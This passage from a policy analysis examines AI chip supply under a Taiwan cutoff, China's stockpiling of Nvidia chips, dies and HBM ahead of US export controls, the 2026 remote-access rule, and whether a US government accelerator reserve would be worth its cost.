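China might also capture Taiwan's factories in working order. Taiwan accounts for about 90% of the world's high-end chips, and the industry made about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026. An occupier would need to restore less than a fifth of Taiwan's share to reach an *f* of 10. Players have tried this in Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI competition. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that computing capacity was the leading reason for China's actions towards Taiwan in around a third of the most recent games, and that players sent troops to seize TSMC's plants. This set Western companies back significantly, but it helped China only in the cases where its players managed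 to resume production. The games show what players consider plausible, but they cannot show whether the plants would run.

The LessWrong author doubts that captured TSMC plants would supply China with chips. Either side might destroy the plants, and China would struggle to get TSMC's engineers to cooperate. The author is more worried about a settlement. China could blockade Taiwan or take some outlying islands, then offer to end the crisis in return for looser export controls or access to technology from TSMC and ASML. China would then receive new chips without having to run captured plants, and the United States would probably get its supply back too.

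Whether this matters depends on how long the cutoff lasts. The essay mentions one estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor output could stay at early-2000s levels for 15 years. With an *f* of 10, 38 points of the original 62-point gap would remain after 20 months. A 15-year cutoff would give China time to catch up in nearly every row of the table.

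A second LessWrong essay, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, tries to calculate the outcome for two fictional companies from *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of an AI race. The American company starts in May 2025 with almost nine times the computing capacity of its Chinese rival. An invasion in November 2026 cuts the flow of new chips to the United States by a factor of up to 18. In the version where computing power drives progress most strongly, the Chinese company matches the total computing the American company has done by late 2028, even though the American company takes over its domestic rivals' chips.

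This result depends almost entirely on how fast Chinese capacity grows. The simulation has the Chinese company's capacity growing fivefold every year, both before and after the invasion, although the essay also says that both countries would be limited to domestic chips. At that rate, Chinese capacity would grow about 22-fold in the slightly less than two years between the invasion and when the totals match, which is far more than Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei.

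### How better algorithms change a frozen stock

A stock of chips can do more each year even if nobody adds to it, because researchers find ways to train and run models with less computation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats such progress as equivalent to owning more hardware. If algorithms become *A* times as efficient each year, the effective size of a frozen stock *S* after *t* years is

effective stock = *S* × *e*^(−*dt*) × *A*^*t*

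An improvement of about 10% a year would therefore make up for 9% attrition. Recent estimates are far higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates gains of about 3.5-fold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* mentions an estimate of sixfold. If progress continued at 3.5-fold a year, a frozen stock would do ten times as much work after two years as it did at the start, even with its failed chips.

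Progress would probably slow during a long cutoff, however, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a model in which halving the growth of computing capacity also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. In one illustrative scenario, AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development through better software alone, which the paper acknowledges is contestable. If AI systems can do much of the research themselves, AI might keep improving quickly even on a frozen stock of chips.

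Another reason to expect a slowdown is that some new methods help mainly in very large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that developers who kept increasing their computing power became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers gained much less. It warns that limits on computing power could therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially. A general cutoff would stop both countries from scaling up, but the United States could still train larger models and make better use of these methods.

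China has had more practice working with few chips. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan described how Chinese companies compensate with mixture-of-experts models and methods such as DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts.

An algorithmic improvement that both sides adopt leaves the catch-up time unchanged, because it multiplies both stocks by the same number, but one that a single side keeps to itself can change it a great deal. If neither country could add chips, China would need algorithms about seven times as efficient as America's to make up for having a seventh of the hardware. That is a lead of about 19 months if algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year. Few developers could keep their methods secret for that long, since researchers publish, change jobs and study each other's models, and governments can steal methods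 they cannot otherwise copy.

### Attacks on data centres and power

The catch-up formula leaves out deliberate damage, which in a war could matter more than attrition. Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI projects relatively easy to sabotage, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

An attacker would have to destroy 62 of the 72 points, or 86% of all American capacity, to erase the American lead at once. If China destroyed 30% of American capacity on the first day, its catch-up time at Huawei's current output would fall from 16 years to less than 13. If Chinese output doubled every year, the same attack would save China only about six months, because most of the gap would close in the last year or two.

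National totals understate the damage that one attack could do to a single project. Companies train their largest models in a few very large data centres, and Colossus 2 alone has the capacity of about 14 sites like Horinger. A company that lost a data centre that large could rent capacity elsewhere, but might have nowhere else to run a training job of that size.

An attack on the power supply does less lasting harm than one on the chips. After a power attack, the chips survive and can compute again when the power returns. Their owner could also move them to a finished building with spare power, where installation takes weeks. In a general cutoff, such a building would probably be easier to replace than the chips inside it.

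The LessWrong essay on war timelines also raises the possibility that China would disable American chip plants, perhaps by cyberattack, and that the United States would retaliate against Chinese ones. With no production on either side, *f* would be zero. Both stocks would shrink by the same proportion each year, so the United States would keep its seven-to-one lead until the chips wore out.

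## What has China gained by stockpiling ahead of export controls?

China has come closer than any other country to having to rely on a stock of accelerators it cannot replenish. Since October 2022 the United States has cut off one type of chip, component or tool after another, usually with some warning, and Chinese companies have used the warning to stock up. They put most of what they bought to use rather than holding it in reserve. They installed the accelerators, and Huawei turned most of its stored dies and memory into finished chips within about two years.

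### Nvidia chips bought before each ban

The October 2022 rule stopped sales of the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast but have slower links between chips. By August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, to be delivered that year, and another $4 billion of GPUs for 2024, according to a Financial Times report carried by Malay Mail (2023). The United States banned both models in October 2023, before the 2024 deliveries were due, so the companies received less than they ordered.

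CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, estimates that Nvidia sold 790,000 A800s and H800s in China before the ban. These would amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents if all were A800s, or 790,000 if all were H800s.

Tencent has said more about its chip stockpile than most companies. In November 2023 its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that Tencent had been the first to order the H800 and had one of China's largest inventories of AI chips, Bloomberg reported. Lau said Tencent had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least two more generations, but expected the export ban to affect its cloud business eventually, according to BusinessLIVE's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (2023). In May 2025 Lau again said Tencent had enough chips to train "for a few more generations", KrASIA reported.

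Six months later, a chip shortage was holding back Tencent's cloud revenue. The company was keeping chips for its own products instead of renting them to customers, according to Mo and Goh (2025), in *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*. Its stock had protected its highest-priority work, but the H800s were only partly responsible, because Tencent had also been buying a newer Nvidia model, the H20.

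Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. It has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, judging by IFP's comparisons with other Nvidia chips, but its memory is faster, which makes it useful for running trained models. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent started preparing for a ban on the H20 in 2024. They asked Nvidia to deliver about a million, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025, according to Nikkei Asia reporting carried by KrASIA. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*.

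The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April, before Nvidia had delivered all the chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 inventory and avoided losing another $1 billion by reusing some of the materials. The buyers had correctly guessed that a ban was coming but ordered too late to get everything they wanted. Even a million H20s would have added only about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The White House allowed H20 sales again that summer, after a three-month ban.

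### Huawei's dies from TSMC

Huawei's die bank was the result of smuggling as well as stockpiling, because US rules already barred the company from using TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through a front company, Sophgo.

Estimates differ on how many TSMC-made AI chip dies Huawei acquired. CSIS, citing its own sources, put the number at over 2 million, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put it at more than 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), based on their own supply-chain data. At that figure, Huawei would have paid about $170 per die.

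Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator uses one of these dies and the more powerful 910C uses two, so 2.9 million dies are enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The chips from both years would contain about 2 million dies, some of them made by SMIC in China. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei also uses up the last of them in 2026.

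Engineers who took apart a Huawei 910C found a TSMC die and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. IFP noted in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found such foreign parts, and suggested that China might not yet be making the chips in volume. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC already had enough capacity to make them in volume.

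The die bank kept Huawei in business until a Chinese supplier could take over, provided SMIC was ready. If it wasn't, Huawei's 2025 output is weak evidence of what Chinese factories could do alone. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 favour the view that SMIC was ready, because they include more than a million chips from the new Ascend 950 series, which Epoch AI expects to depend much more on SMIC.

### Thirteen million stacks of memory

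Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that Washington planned to restrict sales of HBM to China. CSIS argued that this gave Huawei ample time to stock up legally. Tom's Hardware, which quotes CSIS in *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, agrees about the stockpiling but disputes other parts of the CSIS report.

The controls took effect on 2 December 2024, but companies had until 31 December to comply with some of them, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks of HBM, 7 million of them in that last month. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million, so more than half of the stockpile arrived after the United States had announced the ban.

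Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks and estimates how many Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of its chips survived packaging.

| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| In China before the controls | 13 million |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs, with eight stacks each | 6.1 million |
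| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, or only about 150,000 if Huawei had received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%. Epoch AI also estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, and expects Huawei to use up the whole stockpile in 2026.

Epoch AI's totals for 2026 imply that Huawei's 910C has about 0.8 times the computing capacity of an H100. If a 910B has half the capacity of a 910C, Huawei's share of the stockpiled HBM will have gone into chips equivalent to about 830,000 H100s by the time it runs out. Nvidia sells that much computing capacity in about two weeks.

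### How a missing part strands the rest

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but expected Huawei to sell far fewer chips because it lacked enough memory. For 2026 they forecast that SMIC could make dies for over 5 million 910Cs, while CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce only about 2 million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of those chips, or fewer than a tenth.

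China's requests in trade talks fit this forecast. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC.

The stockpiled memory also ties Huawei to an old design. Most of the stacks hold 16 GB and are HBM2E, an older generation. Huawei's new Ascend 950DT needs faster stacks of at least 24 GB, so it can't use the old ones. To use them, Huawei has to keep making the 910C, which has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The 950DT's dies are about 400 square millimetres, which makes them less likely to contain a defect.

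Huawei got around part of the shortage by designing another version of the chip, the 950PR, to use a cheaper, slower type of memory that CXMT could already make in quantity. The 950PR has half the 910C's memory bandwidth. Epoch AI describes it as a chip for prefill, the step in which a model processes a user's prompt before writing an answer. Prefill depends less on bandwidth than writing the answer does.

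Patel and colleagues had thought such memory unsuitable for running leading models at scale, and predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now expects it to make 1.5 million, half of them 950PRs. Huawei therefore kept its chip count up after most of the stockpile was gone, but many of those chips are good at only part of the work.

### Chipmaking tools

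Much less is known about stockpiled chipmaking tools, and most of the evidence comes from Patel and colleagues. When the United States restricts a type of machine, Japan and the Netherlands often wait six months to add matching controls, or never add them. Chinese companies can use the delay to order several years' worth of equipment from suppliers in those countries.

Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27% more than the year before. That made it the world's fourth-largest buyer, although it had bought almost nothing in 2022. It uses the machines in its own factories and takes some apart to copy them. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on a trade blacklist. By September 2025 the United States had not done so, but the tools were still useful for expanding CXMT's factories.

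Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, and 80,000 by the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Hoarded tools explain only part of this growth, because China can still buy many machines legally, including an older ASML lithography model good enough for 7 nm chips. The spending figures also don't separate machines in storage from machines in use.

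China may now be stocking up on machines for hybrid bonding, a way of joining stacked dies directly. Huawei plans to use this technique for its AI chips from 2030, and the United States doesn't restrict most of the equipment. China accounted for about 27% of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal. Chinese companies could be preparing for a ban or equipping new factories.

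### Smuggled, licensed and rented chips

A buyer can stockpile legally only until a ban takes effect. China has kept getting computing power afterwards by other routes, which can make its stockpiles seem larger or longer-lasting than they were.

**Smuggling** brought banned chips worth $1 billion into China in the months after the H20 ban alone, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Smugglers also supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues describe how two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, sent it to China attached to non-working chips. Epoch AI estimates how much HBM was sent from unusual jumps in the two companies' monthly revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

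**Licensed sales** depend on continuing American approval. Since 15 January 2026, the United States has reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rule, from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment and exporters to list any remote users based in China. It is unclear how many H200s have reached China.

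**Renting computing abroad** gave Chinese companies access to chips they could not import. The October 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had once advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says the 2023 rule always banned such rentals.

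### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS released it. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world uses controlled American chips to provide large amounts of computing to a company headquartered in China. The rule also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold is

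12,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 8) = 750 H100s

It would take 750 H100s more than a year to finish the training run that 10,000 could finish in about 29 days. A company can't easily avoid the limit by splitting its work between data centres, because those that share work count as one. The rule also applies to rentals through intermediaries and to chips installed before November. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users, if the companies file the paperwork.

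Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that report their shipments each month. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

This is a serious problem for Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, because it trains on rented computing power and prefers foreign providers. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas access. Reuters' source said that capacity in China could not make up for the loss, and estimated that the next flagship, Kimi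 K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

The forecast comes from a single unnamed person and assumes a complete loss of access, though BIS could still grant some licences. Moonshot is also looking for computing in Europe, but the rule applies there too. The main weakness of renting compared with stockpiling is that a company that loses its rental contract can no longer use the chips. Tencent kept the H800s it had bought when Nvidia's sales to China stopped in 2023.

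The same rule closed another source of supply. TSMC could previously run its own tests to show that a Chinese customer's design fell outside the controls, but it now has to presume that advanced designs need a licence. The company has halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer has a licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Some Chinese AI chip designers used TSMC's 7 nm process until the day the rule took effect. They had much less warning than HBM buyers had in 2024. WilmerHale notes that shipments already on their way could continue under the old rules only if they arrived within 30 days.

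### Beijing's own limits on foreign chips

The Chinese government made some foreign chips harder to buy while Chinese companies were stockpiling them. In August 2025 it reportedly told publicly owned data centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, according to Martindale's *China mandates domestic firms source 50% of chips from Chinese producers*. Regulators then banned purchases of two weakened Nvidia chips, the RTX Pro 6000D and the H20, which the United States had only recently allowed to be sold to China again.

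In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel orders for them. According to Asia Financial's *China Blocks Use of Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centres*, most Chinese data centres have received some state money, though it was unclear whether the requirement applied nationwide. Nvidia put its share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero, down from 95% in 2022.

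IFP suggested in October 2025 that Beijing might be restricting chip purchases to bargain for a better chip. It expected the restrictions to be short-lived or to narrow, since Huawei could not meet demand. Five months later, Beijing was still restricting purchases of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed.

These limits may have deprived China of more computing power than its stockpiled memory provided. TechInsights' estimate of Chinese demand implied purchases of 1.6 to 2 million H200s, about twice the 830,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei could make from its stored HBM. Nvidia could not have supplied them all quickly, but Beijing was still evidently willing to give up some computing power to protect the market for Chinese chips.

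A July 2026 proposal would go further by barring Chinese chip designers from using foreign foundries such as TSMC and Samsung. China's commerce ministry consulted companies about the plan, according to Xataka's *China va a hacer todo lo posible por ganar la carrera*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Designers would then have to compete for SMIC's limited capacity. The plan was still under consultation, and the American rule has already cut off much of the same access since November.

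### What the hoards bought

The stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) gave Huawei an extra 12 to 18 months. China made almost no HBM in 2025, so without the stockpile Huawei would have depended mainly on smuggled HBM, enough for about 150,000 of its 910C chips that year. The stockpile let Huawei keep selling hundreds of thousands of chips while CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, prepared to make its own HBM.

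That was not long enough for Chinese memory to fully replace the stockpile. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will support only about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 430,000 from stockpiled and previously smuggled memory. Once that older memory runs out, Huawei will have to rely on CXMT's growth, more smuggling and chips with slower memory.

By the end of 2025, chips built with memory that Huawei had stockpiled came to about 610,000 H100-equivalents, or 30% of China's total. Smuggled chips made up about a third. Much of the rest was Nvidia chips that companies had bought legally before each ban. Those companies needed computing power and would have bought many of the same chips even if no ban had been coming.

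For training, the Nvidia chips were probably the more valuable part of the stock. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, about 0.25% of the A800s and H800s sold in China. A small stock of good chips was therefore enough to train a model that rivalled American ones at the time. The shortage affected running models for users more than training them. Moonshot's users complained that Kimi K2 was slow when it came out in July 2025, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model because it feared similar problems.

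Stockpiles alone don't explain how close Chinese models have stayed to American ones. Chinese developers also rented Nvidia chips abroad, found ways to train models with less computing power, and allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the architecture.

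The same problem makes the recent delays hard to interpret. The Chinese developer Z.AI (also called Zhipu) missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that those defences would mainly slow smaller updates, while the loss of rented computing would affect the large training runs for flagship models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind in September and could fall nine months behind. Distillation, rented computing and stored memory are all becoming scarcer at about the same time, so a wider gap in 2027 would not show how much each shortage had contributed.

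If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind their Chinese rivals after the licensing deadline in February, that would be better evidence of the value of owning chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that these two companies depend more on overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones.

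## Would a government reserve of accelerators be worth its cost?

Chinese companies were able to stock up before several export controls because Washington had signalled them in advance. American buyers would most likely lose their supply through a blockade of Taiwan or a war over it, which might come without such warning. A government reserve would therefore have to be in place beforehand, and taxpayers would pay for it every year, even if no cutoff came.

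### How long the United States could manage without Taiwan

In early 2022, White House officials urged chip companies to study what would happen if Taiwan's factories stopped. The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned a confidential report from the consulting firm McKinsey, and Mickle disclosed its findings in the New York Times in 2026. McKinsey found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips for several months, but that a stoppage would cut US economic output by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. It expected the largest economic crisis since the Great Depression.

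The officials and the association both wanted Congress to subsidise American chip plants, so they had reason to welcome large numbers. Bloomberg Economics put the cost to the world economy at over $10 trillion, but that figure covers the whole cost of a conflict. The McKinsey study also predates the AI boom. By December 2026 AI investment had become a major driver of US growth, according to AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona*, and much of that money pays for data centres that would stand empty without new chips.

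Most companies would not have several months' worth of chips in stock. During the pandemic shortage, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said American companies were holding about five days' worth.

### Data centres, weapons and ordinary industry

An AI company keeps the chips it buys, whereas a carmaker sells them in its cars. If new supply stopped, data centres could keep running the accelerators they already had, and at an annual failure rate of 6% to 9%, more than 90% would still be working after a year. Capacity would stop growing, which would hurt companies that had planned to more than double it, but existing services could continue.

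A car plant would stop if it ran out of any one of the chips it needs. Taiwan makes about a third of the basic chips used in products such as cars, tractors and pacemakers, Mickle reports. During the pandemic, a shortage of a 16-cent microcontroller halted car production, according to Newkirk (2025) in *An "Open Foundational" Chip Design Standard and Buyers' Group*. Such chips come in many versions that manufacturers can't swap without redesigning the product. Much of the projected 11% fall in output would presumably come from factories like these, and no reserve of accelerators would restart them.

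The Pentagon buys too few chips to have much influence on the market, according to the Eisenhower School's *Warfighter Advantage* (2025), a report by students at the National Defense University. The report describes a GlobalFoundries plant in New York State as a critical source of secure, older chips for defence companies. Weapons therefore depend less on TSMC's newest processes than data centres do.

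Demand for weapons is rising, however. The United States may have used more than half its stock of four important munitions against Iran, according to a CSIS analysis cited in CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said replacing them could take "months to years". Each missile needs a small number of particular chips, and its design may stay the same for a decade or more. Storing those chips for years makes sense because newer chips would not replace them.

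Military AI is the part of defence that does need accelerators. Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force major and a fellow at a Georgetown University research centre, argues in the op-ed *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), carried by QOSHE, that armed forces may have to retrain their models quickly as a battle changes, which can take thousands of GPUs. The United States will have about 37 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, so even 10,000 H100s would be only 0.03% of the national total. But classified work has to run in separate data centres, usually on military bases and staffed only by US citizens, and those may not have enough chips for a sudden increase in demand.

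### Why an idle chip adds nothing while factories are full

A country's accelerators are either running or in storage:

total = running chips + stored chips

When factories are already making all the chips they can, a government that buys one for storage takes it from a company that would have used it. If a cutoff then comes, the country has as many chips as it would have had without the reserve, but it has lost the work the stored chips could have done in the meantime.

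A running chip is also easier to use in an emergency, because it is already installed and its operators know it works. Storing chips prevents some wear, but avoiding a few failures this way means losing a year's computing from every stored chip.

Chip factories were still full at the end of 2026. At a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, joked to customers that he had no more wafers to share with them, according to Mint's *'No more wafers'*. CNAS concluded from the shortage that the United States should put every chip to its highest-value use. The falling rents for Blackwell chips in November weaken that argument a little. If data centres had chips they could not rent out, storing some of them would take less computing out of use.

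The argument also assumes that when the government needs chips, it can take over those already in use. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts for national defence and fill them first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The President can also allocate scarce materials and services, as Schadlow writes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*.

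In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get unrestricted military use of Anthropic's models. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, said in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no government had used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. Ordering a cloud company to serve the military before other customers would be closer to the Act's usual purpose, but the company could still challenge the order in court. Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. Most of its powers were set to expire on 30 September 2026, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the bill to extend them for five years would add conditions to the President's power to make companies put certain orders first.

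### When a reserve does add something

A reserve increases the total number of chips if it leads manufacturers to make chips they would not otherwise have made. Newkirk proposes that the government promise to buy large, steady quantities every year for five years or more, long enough for a company to build a factory and recover part of its cost. The proposal is for cheap, older chips, but the method could work for accelerators too.

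A government contract for more chips would expand supply slowly. TSMC needs more than five years to develop a new technology, prepare the factories and reach high-volume production, Wei said in July (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Adding plants for an existing process is faster but still takes years, so a government that signed a contract now would mostly displace other buyers at first. TSMC might have built some of the extra capacity anyway, since it had just raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion because of demand from AI companies. If the government did get additional chips, it would usually do better to run them or rent them out than to store them.

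Storing chips that have no electricity to run on doesn't reduce the computing available. When power is scarcer than chips, as it was in 2024 and 2025, a government could also keep chip factories busy by buying the chips that AI companies turn down.

Spare parts keep more chips working at little cost. They mostly come from factories with more spare capacity, so buying them does not take accelerators away from anyone.

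A reserve at a protected site can add capacity that survives an attack, whereas the government could not requisition chips from a commercial data centre that an enemy had destroyed. Only part of a protected reserve needs to be idle. Ten thousand H100s draw about 14 megawatts, including their servers and cooling. A guarded site can be supplied with that much power, so the military can use the chips there every day. A reserve of a million would need about a hundred times as much power, and storing the chips in a guarded warehouse would be far cheaper than running them in a guarded data centre.

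Ownership matters most to users who could not requisition anyone else's chips. The Defense Production Act gives no such power to a university, a hospital or an allied government that rents its computing from American companies, and in a crisis those companies might have to serve the Pentagon first. The argument that a reserve adds little to a country's total is also weaker for small countries. The United States has about 72% of the world's capacity, so a reserve there would take most of its chips from American users. A country with 1% would increase its own total, because nearly all of the chips would come from foreign users. It would still have little reason to leave them idle, since it could run them at home and redirect them under its own laws.

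### A break-even example

A government can compare the yearly cost of a stored chip with the chance that a long cutoff will make it valuable. An H200 costs roughly $35,000, including its share of a server. H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026 and H200s for more, so the H100 rate understates the cost of leaving an H200 idle.

Suppose that electricity, space, staff and repairs cost 40 cents an hour. An owner who stores the chip for a year gives up

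($2.74 − $0.40) × 8,760 hours ≈ $20,500

The chip also loses value as newer models appear. If its rent falls in a straight line to zero over six years, the first year accounts for about 30% of its lifetime income, so its value drops by $10,500 that year. Interest and storage might cost another 5%, or $1,750, for a total of $12,250.

The cost of stockpiling a chip depends on what would have happened to it otherwise. If it would have been running, the country loses $20,500 of computing. If nobody could have run it, or nobody would have made it without the government's order, the cost is the $12,250 loss in value. Adding the two figures would count some of the cost twice, because rent normally compensates an owner for the loss in value.

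Let *p* be the chance that a long cutoff begins during the year. An extra chip breaks even if its value in a cutoff, *V*, satisfies

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × $24,500 = $36,750

where $24,500 is what the chip is worth after a year without a cutoff and $36,750 is its price plus interest and storage. This gives

*V* = $24,500 + $12,250 ÷ *p*

For a chip taken from a running data centre, the calculation is different, because the country would have had that chip in the cutoff anyway. The reserve's only benefit is that the government controls the chip from the first day and does not have to requisition it. That control has to be worth

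*B* = $20,500 ÷ *p*

The table converts both results into dollars per hour. For the extra chip, it assumes three years of use during the cutoff. For the displaced chip, it assumes that requisitioning would have taken three months, so the reserve provides three months of earlier use.

| Yearly chance of a long cutoff | Value an extra chip must have in the cutoff | Equivalent rent over three years | Value that immediate control of a displaced chip must have | Equivalent value of each hour gained |
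|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.25 million | $48 | $2.05 million | $936 |
| 2% | $637,000 | $25 | $1.03 million | $468 |
| 5% | $270,000 | $11 | $410,000 | $187 |
| 10% | $147,000 | $6 | $205,000 | $94 |
| 20% | $86,000 | $3.70 | $103,000 | $47 |

If the chance of a cutoff is 5% a year, an extra chip pays for itself if it would rent for about $11 an hour during the cutoff, four times the October price. That is plausible, since H100s rented by the hour cost more than $8 in 2023, when factories were adding supply every month. The displaced chip would need to be worth $187 an hour, or 68 times the October price. Very few uses are that valuable, though a military that had to retrain a model in days might have one.

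The results depend heavily on how long the cutoff lasts. If it ended after a year, the extra chip would have to earn roughly $30 an hour instead of $11. A blockade of a few weeks would hardly raise the chip's value, so *p* should be the chance of a long cutoff only, which is lower than the chance of a crisis over Taiwan. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. Admiral Philip Davidson told the US Senate in 2021 that the threat to Taiwan could materialise within six years, but Mickle notes that many defence planners doubted China could act that soon.

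The cost of a reserve also depends on market prices. If H100 rents fell to $1 an hour, leaving a chip idle for a year would cost about $5,300, a quarter of what it cost in October. A government that wants a reserve should therefore wait for a glut, when its orders would also help keep factories open.

Spare parts are a much better purchase by the same calculation. Suppose a part costs $500 and loses value as quickly as the chip. At a 5% chance of a cutoff, it has to be worth $3,850 when the cutoff comes to justify buying it. If only one part in five ever replaced a broken one, each part used would have to be worth about $19,000, still well below the ordinary price of the accelerator it keeps working.

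### Five designs

| Design | What the government pays for | Computing lost before a cutoff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum-style reserve | Finished accelerators in storage | High while factories are full | The chips become outdated |
| Emergency contracts with data centres | A right to use running chips | Almost none | Security of classified work |
| Reserve that controls the pace of AI | Most or all new accelerators | High, by design | Very large cost and concentration of power |
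| Component store | Dies, memory and spare parts | Low for parts, high for memory | Useless without packaging |
| New factories | Subsidies or purchase commitments | None | Takes years |

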